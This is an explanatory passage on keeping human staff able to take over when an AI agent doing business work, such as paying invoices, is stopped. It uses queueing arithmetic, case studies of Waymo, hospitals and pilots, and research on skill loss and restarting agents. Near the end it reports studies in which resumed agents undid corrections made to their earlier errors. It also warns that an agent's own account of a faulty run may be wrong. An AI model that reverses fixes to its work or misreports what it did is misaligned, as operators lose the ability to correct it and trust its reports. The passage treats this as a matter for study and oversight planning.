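Each clerk can process 12 invoices an hour, so the 1,200 that arrive each day require 100 clerk-hours, but the five clerks can work only 40. The backlog therefore grows by 60 clerk-hours a day, from 72 at the start to 372 after five days, which is more than nine days' work for the five clerks. Working in a better order changes who waits, but the backlog still grows as long as arrivals exceed capacity.

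The clerks fall behind the two-day promise almost at once. At the end of the first day, 32 of the original 72 clerk-hours of work remain, and the next 1,200 invoices join the queue. Of the 80 clerk-hours available over the following two days, the clerks spend 32 on the old work and 48 on the new. That is enough for 576 of the new invoices, so the other 624 are late.

Keeping pace with new invoices would take 12.5 clerks, and only capacity beyond that reduces the backlog. With 15 clerks, the company has 20 spare clerk-hours a day and clears the original 72-clerk-hour backlog in 3.6 days.

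If a fallback team has only slightly more capacity than it needs on average, work will still wait in a long queue, because it arrives unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, one person handles items that arrive at random and take widely varying times. The average number of items waiting or in hand is *ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)*, where *ρ* is the share of the time that the person is busy. A person who is busy 80% of the time has an average of 4 items, and one who is busy 95% of the time has 19.

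A fault that stops a whole fleet of agents is hard to cover because a small pool of spare people is no longer enough. Suppose an insurer runs 40 agents, each doing the work of five people, and each agent is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. Three or fewer are down at once 99.9% of the time, so 15 spare people are nearly always enough. But a fault in the model or in a shared data source stops all 40, and then the insurer needs 200 people.

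### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests left the remote staff with a backlog.

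Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that lights began to fail at noon and that its cars coped for several hours. At about 17:00 requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 17:55 the company suspended its service. Between noon and 23:00, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

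SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people retrieved cars by hand at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's percentage, and that one ambulance was delayed 40 minutes. It also reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one caller waited 53 minutes. The power cut had overloaded both the hotline and the system the cars used to reach a human.

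A normal fallback can have few staff for the number of machines it supports. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That works when few cars need help at once. Waymo hasn't published how many staff were on duty during the power cut, so outsiders can't calculate how far demand exceeded capacity.

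Most of the remedies Waymo lists reduce or reorder the requests that cars send to staff. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an alert. Waymo also told the city that it had begun to triage problems. Cutting requests is faster than hiring, but each request is a safety check, so Waymo has to be right that the cars don't need the ones it removes.

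The order in which staff help the cars may matter too. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. An office backlog can have the same problem, for example when 50 payments are waiting for someone to correct one supplier record.

A single cause has since affected many cars again. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 18 November that Waymo had again suspended service in the city, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets.

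### Hospitals without their computers

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations of going back to manual work, and their results vary widely. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) compared three Swedish emergency departments that lost the same records system for 96 hours in 2017.

| Department | Substitute for the patient list | Extra staff | Median stay, before and during | Patients per bed, before and during |
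|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norrköping | None | One doctor, daytime | 3 h 34 min → 4 h 50 min | 0.71 → 1.59 |
| Linköping | Simple digital list | A full team | 3 h 56 min → 4 h 15 min | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor for triage, daytime | 2 h 47 min → 2 h 51 min | 0.45 → 0.47 |

Patients arrived at about the usual rate in all three departments, so the crowding at Norrköping came from slower work. Wretborn and colleagues suspect that its staff struggled without an overview of who was in the department. They can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the staff with only three departments, and Motala's small size may have helped it. Still, a whiteboard is cheap, and an invoice team can easily keep a shared list of who is working on what.

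Motala kept patients moving, but the share of staff reports that rated the workload as high rose from 23% to 41%. People can sustain that for four days but perhaps not for a month. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average interruption at more than 24 days when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to work without its systems.

Manual work can also go well. *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack* (Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the prescriptions of 250 inpatients after a hospital switched to paper in July 2025, and found two minor copying errors and no delays in treatment. The mandatory paper periods it reviewed were two weekends, and a psychiatric hospital probably orders fewer urgent drugs and tests than an emergency department, so the result may not hold in busier places.

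Clinicians at the workshop described in *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* had a worse experience. They recalled chaotic moves to paper during night shifts, with nobody leading and no agreed procedure. They suggested action cards, which tell each person what to do first. A card for the invoice company's night staff could fit on one page, with the bank's telephone number at the top.

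Manual work also creates more work later. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a 2020 ransomware attack on a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network, after which staff had to match the images and notes from the interruption to each patient's chart and dictate the reports again. If each hand-paid invoice takes one minute to enter into the accounting system, 760 of them add almost 13 hours of clerical work after the emergency.

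### Ways to leave less for people to do

A company that can't find enough clerks can reduce the work instead. The table compares four ways to do this with the same backlog. Every row includes 8.7 hours for checking the 260 suspect invoices, and the other figures use invented but plausible rates.

| Choice | Clerk-hours | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything by hand | 72 | 12 invoices an hour | No margin for absence |
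| Do only the urgent part | 34 | 300 of the 760 are urgent | The other 460 go out late |
| Run a reduced service | 47 | Clerks manage 20 an hour by skipping some steps | Somebody has to do the skipped steps later |
| Use a simpler program | 28 | The program pays 70% | Nobody has kept it up to date |
| Switch to another model | 34 | Clerks check every result | The new model shares the fault |

Hillel Yaffe, a hospital in Israel, chose to **do only the urgent part** of its work when ransomware locked all its computers in October 2021. Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024) report in *When all computers shut down* that the hospital stopped every procedure that wasn't life-saving and asked ambulances to take milder cases elsewhere. Over the eight weeks to full recovery, it averaged 143 operations a week, compared with 243 in the same weeks of 2019. Heart catheterisations held steady at about 27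 a week, and births fell only slightly.

Somebody still has to know which work is urgent. At first, Hillel Yaffe's staff didn't have a list of the patients on their own wards. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 316 harms from 59 studies and from Reddit posts, and found two groups at particular risk: patients for whom minutes matter, such as those with strokes, and patients who depend on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly, such as people with diabetes. A list of only today's emergencies would miss the second group. The equivalent for the invoice company is a small supplier that can't pay its staff without the money, even though its invoice isn't overdue.

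Turning work away can also overload somebody else. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one organisation to disruptions at nearby emergency departments. A company that plans to send its overflow to an outside accounting firm should ask whether the firm's other clients plan to do the same.

**A reduced service** keeps all the work going but does less for each case. The clerks could pay only into accounts that the finance department had confirmed before the run, and leave the emails and record updates until the following week. They shouldn't skip comparing bank details to save time, because that step catches the fault they are recovering from.

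A simpler program could pay any invoice whose account number matches the finance department's list and whose amount is below a limit, and pass the rest to clerks. A large hospital tried something similar during 90 minutes of planned maintenance. According to *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications*, the hospital had 1,936 inpatients at the time, and staff used a basic look-up and prescribing program to issue 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes 40 seconds each. The program worked, but on a quiet night, with advance notice and a light load. The invoice company's version must not read the corrupted list or run on the harness that the company has just stopped.

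**Another model** is the quickest replacement to arrange, but also the easiest to trust too much. In the invoice example, it would fail immediately if it read the same corrupted supplier list. Even if the old model was at fault, the new one may make similar mistakes. The company can easily test this by giving the new model invoice 412 and the other known failures, with all outside actions blocked. Passing would show only that it avoids the errors already found, so clerks should still check its results.

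These choices work well together. A simple program could take the routine invoices while clerks start with the urgent ones among the rest. But if 1,200 new invoices keep arriving every day, sorting them by urgency only changes which suppliers wait.

### The handover record

The clerks who arrive at 08:00 know nothing about the run. The journal contains everything they need, but its entries describe single actions, and nobody can read 1,320 of them before starting work. The person on duty should condense the journal into a short handover record that covers what the agent did, what is uncertain, what must not be repeated and what is due next. The table shows an example written at 00:30, assuming the bank has extended its hold on the queue until noon.

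| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Done | Invoices 1–180: paid from the correct list. Leave them alone. |
| Uncertain | Invoices 181–440: bank details may be wrong. The bank has released 180 of these payments and is holding the others. It hasn't confirmed receiving the payment for invoice 440. |
| Do not repeat | Don't pay any of invoices 181–440 again until the bank confirms what happened to the first payment. Don't use supplier list version 8. Don't restart the overnight job. |
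| Due next | Check the held payments before noon. Then check the released ones and ask the bank to recall the wrong ones. Start invoices 441–1,200, due by the end of tomorrow. |

Every entry should also state who wrote it, when, and where the information came from. "The bank is holding the others" is more useful with "confirmed by telephone, 23:58" added, because the clerk can judge whether to ask the bank again. Hillel Yaffe's paper binders are a good model. The first page set the order of the documents, and every sheet had a place for the date, the hour and the doctor's signature.

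The third row matters more for people than for software. A harness can attach an idempotency key to each payment, but a clerk typing a payment into the bank's website probably has no such protection. Two clerks can also pick up the same invoice. To prevent this, clerks can claim each invoice on a shared list before paying it. The list also provides the overview that Norrköping lacked.

The agent shouldn't write the record, since its account of the run may contain the mistake that caused the stop. The harness can fill in the counts from the journal, and a person should compare them with the bank's list. The company also needs a copy of the record, such as a printout, that doesn't depend on the systems it may have to shut down.

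Few organisations seem ready to produce such a record. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. Eleven admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across systems, and only four had tested how they would handle an incident involving AI or an agent. The sample is very small, but thinking about these problems is part of the respondents' jobs.

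### What financial regulators require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for losing any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, which would presumably include an agent doing such work. Article 28 requires an exit plan that lets the firm leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaking its legal duties or harming its service to clients. The firm must document, test and review the plan, and identify ways to move the work to another provider or back in-house.

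DORA also requires the contract to include a transition period, during which the provider keeps the service running while the firm moves away. That helps when a provider is closing down or raising its prices, but not when the firm has pulled an agent for misbehaving, because the firm can't let the service continue. In that case the firm has to rely on the contingency measures that DORA separately requires to keep the business going in the meantime.

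Article 29 is relevant to choosing a second model. Before signing a contract, a firm must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would depend on several contracts with the same provider or closely connected providers. Two agents from different sellers could create this dependence if both run on one company's model.

British rules focus on the service rather than the supplier. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* requires banks and insurers to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption they could accept, for each important service. The tolerance must include a length of time and can add other measures, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. Firms must assume the disruption will happen, however unlikely it seems, and stay within the tolerance even if a third party provides the service.

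The invoice company's payments to its own suppliers probably wouldn't count as an important service under these rules, which concern services to outside users, but the company could still use the method. It might decide to accept 40% of normal volume for three days. Five clerks can process exactly that, 480 of 1,200 invoices a day. But by the end of the third day, the backlog would be 252 clerk-hours, more than six days' work for the same five people. A tolerance stated only as a share of capacity can hide long delays, so the company should also limit how late any invoice may be.

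The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it when a firm can't be sure its data is sound, as the invoice company couldn't at 23:40. *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, allows a degraded service, but usually only when its benefits outweigh those of staying closed until everything works.

### The cost of spare capacity

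Few companies need to keep enough people on standby to do all of an agent's work. A company that did would save nothing by automating the work. For the invoice run, it would need 12.5 idle clerks.

Fallback work uses little of the time the agent saves. The agent replaces 100 clerk-hours a night, or 25,000 over 250 nights. If the company has to stop it twice a year and each stop takes 72 clerk-hours, the total is 144 hours, or 0.6% of the saving. The expense is in keeping people available who know how to do the work, though they can do other jobs in the meantime. Waymo keeps more than 100 specialists on call for its worst incidents, besides a permanent response team.

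Borrowed staff are less dependable than they appear in a plan. If a model fault stops the payments, customer complaints and payroll agents on the same morning, three departments may call the same five clerks. The company should keep one list of who has promised help to whom, and count each person once. It also has to decide whose work stops while those clerks are helping.

Some work can't wait for borrowed staff. When a delay of minutes could injure someone, running the service safely means paying people who are often idle, and the company should subtract that cost from the saving before it decides to automate. If the remaining saving is too small, it can give the agent a smaller share of the work. A company that leaves 480 of its 1,200 daily invoices with five clerks gets less from its agent, but if the agent is stopped, it has five people available who are in practice at paying invoices.

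## Keeping people able to take over

Five clerks can clear the invoice company's backlog in 1.8 days only if each still processes 12 invoices an hour. If the agent has paid the invoices for a year and the clerks are out of practice, each might process only 8. The 760 untouched invoices would then take 95 clerk-hours instead of 63.3. Adding the 8.7 hours for checking suspect invoices brings the total to about 104 clerk-hours, up from 72. That is 2.6 working days, so the company would miss its two-day deadline.

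A much smaller slowdown would have the same result. The five clerks have 80 hours in two days, with 71.3 left for the 760 invoices after the checking. To finish in time, they need to average 10.7 invoices an hour, only 11% below their old speed. If another 1,200 invoices arrive every day, keeping up takes almost 19 clerks at the slower rate, compared with 12.5 at their old speed.

The slowdown here is invented. Most of the evidence on whether people lose skills they have handed to machines comes from studies of pilots, doctors, programmers and students, none of whom had delegated a whole job to an agent.

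### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes why operators of automated industrial plants can struggle to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that operators used to maintain through routine work, which the machine now does. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before but have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

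Watching the machine doesn't replace practice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clerk who stayed up to watch the invoice agent would have seen 90 minutes of correct payments before the first wrong one.

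Bainbridge acknowledges that the argument doesn't hold when alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of experience during normal work. Clerks will keep some of their skills if an agent passes them 50 difficult invoices a day, but not if it runs for a year without their involvement.

People may be unable to take over because they have lost a skill they once had, because they don't know the current situation, or because they joined after the automation and never learned the work. NASA slides on the causes of airline accidents make a similar division. Each problem needs a different remedy. A clerk who has lost a skill needs practice, one who doesn't know what the agent did last night needs a good handover record, and a new clerk who has never paid an invoice needs training.

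Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in suddenly has no such time. Most of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills to draw on.

### Pilots: hands and judgement

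*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, and all reported thorough early training in flying and navigating without automation.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. When they flew the arrival with the autopilot off, they strayed from 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot, and a difference that small could be chance. They did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. Without the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next leg of the route, only one of the 16 pilots avoided every navigation error. Four didn't set the final course printed on their chart, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing. Nearly all could still work the old radio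 equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers also switched off the warnings that report faulty instruments, and then made some instruments fail. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning.

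If clerks are like pilots, they may still enter payments quickly but be worse at noticing that an account number doesn't match the invoice. After a bad run, that would be more dangerous than slow entry, because it affects checking as well as speed.

The study probably measured lost skill, since the pilots had once learned these tasks and none had kept practicing the old form of navigation. It can't prove a loss, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they began to rely on automation. Poor awareness may also have contributed, since pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing, but they may have been less attentive in general.

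Later work found that hand skills fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The test measured how closely pilots followed the approach path, whereas Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, which may explain why the two studies' results differ. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in ways other than practice.

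### Doctors: a drop in Poland, none in Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened to colonoscopies done without AI after four Polish centres began using such a system in late 2021. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

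Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, when they used AI for some patients but not others, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations without it (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

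The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) considers differences between the patients the main concern, and it isn't clear that the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. Even when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced, but adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The later group also included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

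Other explanations are the season or a decline that had already begun. Zhou also points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. Doctors in a hurry would have found fewer growths without losing any skill. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any loss probably affected the detection of less serious growths.

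Another study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline. A single centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and followed its doctors from January 2021 to December 2023. The analysis covered 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined with AI. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high adenoma detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

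*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) makes that criticism and reports a trial with a different design. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
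|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had clearly improved or declined by the last phase. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. But the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

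Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work declined, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. One possible cause is a change in attention, since an earlier experiment found that people's eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking it.

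A temporary loss would still hurt the invoice company, because the deadline passes before the clerks who take over the morning after a stop can readjust. They are in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

### Programmers and students: skill never gained

People who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill to do it themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. On a later quiz about Trio, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

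The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably how they learned. Finding faults is also the skill people need most when they have to take over from an agent.

Within the AI group, scores varied with how people used the assistant. Twelve programmers asked for explanations or asked about concepts, and their subgroups averaged between 65% and 86%. Another 12 relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and their subgroups averaged between 24% and 39%. The programmers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because a person using an agent doesn't even have to think through a question, but they didn't test this.

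AI may affect people who already have a skill partly by reducing their effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In each, one group worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 available and the other without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

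| Final problems, done without AI | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second of the two experiments on fractions is more reliable. The first excluded people who did badly early on, but AI help let some weak participants through. The second used a test given before the AI was available, and the difference shrank. The difference in skipping became small enough to be due to chance. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints.

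These experiments measured a short-term drop in performance and willingness to try. They don't show that people lost a skill permanently or failed to gain one, because the participants could already do simple fractions or answer an easy reading question, the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. The participants also received the same pay whether or not they answered correctly, so they had less reason to persist than a clerk does.

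Results from longer studies conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised people's later unaided scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. Fan concludes that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

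Newcomers to colonoscopy have also done reasonably well. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no measurable loss of skill after using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better in unaided examinations than those who had trained without it. That is a very small sample, but there is a plausible reason these trainees differed from the programmers. A trainee who sees a marked spot still has to examine and judge it, while a new clerk who arrives each morning to find 1,200 invoices already paid doesn't get that kind of practice.

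### Practice and rotation

The most direct remedy is for people to keep doing some of the work. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly consistent. Recent practice predicted how well the 126 pilots flew, and the pilots in the simulator were worst at tasks they no longer practised. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying for four months. Those pilots' hand skills held up well, but their recall of procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations declined significantly. No one in these studies was randomly assigned to a particular amount of practice, so the results don't show how much practice an operator needs.

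A working paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying during normal flights. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) in the United States and EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) in Europe also include guidance on manual flight, although the European recommendations are not mandatory.

Pilots don't always practise flying by hand when they have the chance. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents said that pilots avoid manual flying because the airline's monitoring system might flag their deviations, and that less experienced pilots practise least. Many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying with passengers on board.

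The invoice company can apply this by scheduling practice and not penalising slow work. Each clerk could spend an hour a week paying invoices by hand, working from the original documents with the agent's output hidden. The invoices should include awkward cases, such as a supplier that has changed its bank, because judgement seems to fade faster than routine skills. Newcomers should practise more than anyone else. Comparing the clerks' payments with the agent's output also gives the company an independent check on the agent.

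**Rotation** spreads the practice across more people. *Flying the Needles* recommends moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flights, or letting them fly both. It bases this on the difference between the two groups and didn't test rotation itself. If the company permanently leaves a share of its invoices with people, as suggested earlier, clerks from other departments could take turns on that work. The more people share it, the longer each goes between turns. A gap of one month seems reasonable, given that pilots' skills had declined after four months, but clerks and pilots are only loosely comparable.

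### Simulators and tests

A simulator lets people practise failures that are too rare or too damaging to wait for. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. An office can build an adequate version cheaply by loading old invoices into a copy of the accounting system and altering some of them.

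Simulator practice has limits that practice on real work doesn't. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey, calls simulators forgiving and says they lack the fatigue, traffic and surprise of real flights. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosis instead of fixed responses.

One result supports that advice. Seven of the 16 pilots in the 747 simulator said that their airline's regular training included puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes, yet they handled the instrument failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training repeats a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a benefit, but the result is still a reason to vary the exercises. The altered invoices might contain duplicates one week and wrong accounts another, and in some weeks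 no invoices would be altered.

**Regular tests** reveal a loss of skill that people may not notice in themselves. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* reports that 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but performed all five below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence. Employers may not know either. In the airline survey, 30% of respondents admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand.

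The company should therefore time its clerks instead of asking them whether they could still do the job. If they average fewer than 10.7 invoices an hour, five of them can't meet the two-day deadline. The company should also count how many altered invoices each clerk catches, because a clerk who skips the checks could still score well on speed. This test measures individuals, so the company still needs whole-team exercises to find out whether the handover works.

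### Predicting before seeing the answer

People can also stay in practice while working with the AI by deciding what they would do before they see its answer. No study here tests this with people who supervise agents. The nearest evidence in Fan's review is a trial by Kumar and colleagues, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided their attempts. Their performance improved by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. But they were practising in a trial, not trying to finish a day's work as a clerk would be.

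Fan also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI than students who never had it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. Both versions improved practice scores, so those scores were not evidence of how well students would do without AI.

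Asking people for more effort isn't always better. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, students who received only reflection questions often failed to act on them, while those who also received direct advice made more revisions. A new clerk who guesses wrong should likewise see the right answer and the reason for it.

In the invoice example, a clerk would read the invoice and write down the account and amount before opening the agent's version. Doing this for all 1,200 invoices would cancel much of the saving, but the company could do it for the random samples it already checks for errors. This should also make those checks more reliable, because a clerk who has already written down an answer is less likely to approve a wrong one.

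This habit also helps the clerk stay aware of the agent's current work, since they see some of it every day. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots monitor more actively, but doubt whether people can stay focused on a system that rarely fails. A short daily task is probably more realistic than asking someone to watch closely all night.

### Skills worth letting go

Keeping staff practised in every skill would waste much of the time that automation saves. An hour of practice a week for five clerks comes to 250 hours a year, or 1% of the 25,000 clerk-hours the agent replaces. The slowdown adds only about 32 hours of work per stop, or 64 a year with two stops, so if the sole aim is to save labour during a stop, the practice takes about four times as many hours as it saves. The company could instead borrow two more clerks, since seven people working at the slower rate would finish in just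 under 1.9 days.

A similar calculation can be made in medicine. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If a clinic gained those 8 points whenever it used AI and lost the Polish study's 6 points whenever it didn't, its patients would benefit overall as long as AI was available for more than about 43% of examinations. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different clinics and the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that using AI may already have weakened doctors' unaided performance in such trials, which would exaggerate the gain.

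Some skills lose their value. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread, since a programmer can look it up in seconds. Liu and colleagues caution that a skill can look easy to delegate and still be necessary for learning something harder. People can leave fractions to a calculator, but they struggle with algebra if they never understood fractions.

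The invoice company can reasonably let its clerks get slower at data entry, because extra people can make up for it. But if clerks lose the ability to recognise a suspicious change of bank details, extra clerks without that ability would only send payments to the wrong accounts faster. Practice should therefore concentrate on judgement, and a written guide can cover the steps that clerks are likely to forget, such as how to submit a payment file.

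The company also has to record which manual work it has given up. If it decides that its clerks no longer need to pay invoices by hand, it should remove those clerks from its estimate of fallback capacity and arrange another way to pay suppliers when the agent is stopped.

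## Deciding whether and how to restart

While the clerks work through the backlog, the invoice company has to decide whether to restart the agent. It has four choices, and it needs to know different things for each.

| Choice | What the operator must know first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resume from a checkpoint | When the fault entered, and what the agent has changed outside since the checkpoint | The restored memory no longer matches the files or the outside systems |
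| Start afresh with the same agent | That the cause was something removable, such as a bad input | The agent makes the same mistake again |
| Change the model or the instructions | That one of them caused the fault, and that the new version handles the known failures | The change introduces new faults |
| Leave the task with people | How much they can do, and for how long | The backlog grows |

### Resuming the old run

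Leaving the agent where it is, pointing out the mistake and letting it continue preserves the most finished work. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well this works. They saved 129 states in which an agent had just made a real error during simulated work, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from them. To recover fully, a model had to correct the error, finish the task and, if there was a customer, tell them about the error.

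Without help, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs. Telling it that there was an error, or where, made almost no difference overall, but giving it a specific repair plan raised the rate to 27%. The average across all the models rose from 2% without help to 5% with a plan. Some of the errors had no known fix, but even when the researchers had shown that one existed, the best model fully recovered only 54% of the time with a plan.

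Repairing the damage before the agent resumes is safer but not completely reliable. When the test software corrected the error, agents later undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Partial repair may achieve little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that, in 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time if they recovered from every error, 18.0% if they recovered from some, and 20.6% if they recovered from none. Easier tasks may account for part of that gap.

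These failures may happen partly because the old history still influences the model. In Shnaidman's *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), a simulated user repeatedly pressed small open models to accept a wrong answer and then withdrew the claim. Retractions and instructions to ignore the claim restored normal answers in only two or three of 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting that part of the conversation restored them in all 14. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model stayed accurate for longer when it saw less of its own history, including its errors. However, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding that models which reason before answering don't have this problem, so it may matter less for newer agents.

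### Starting afresh

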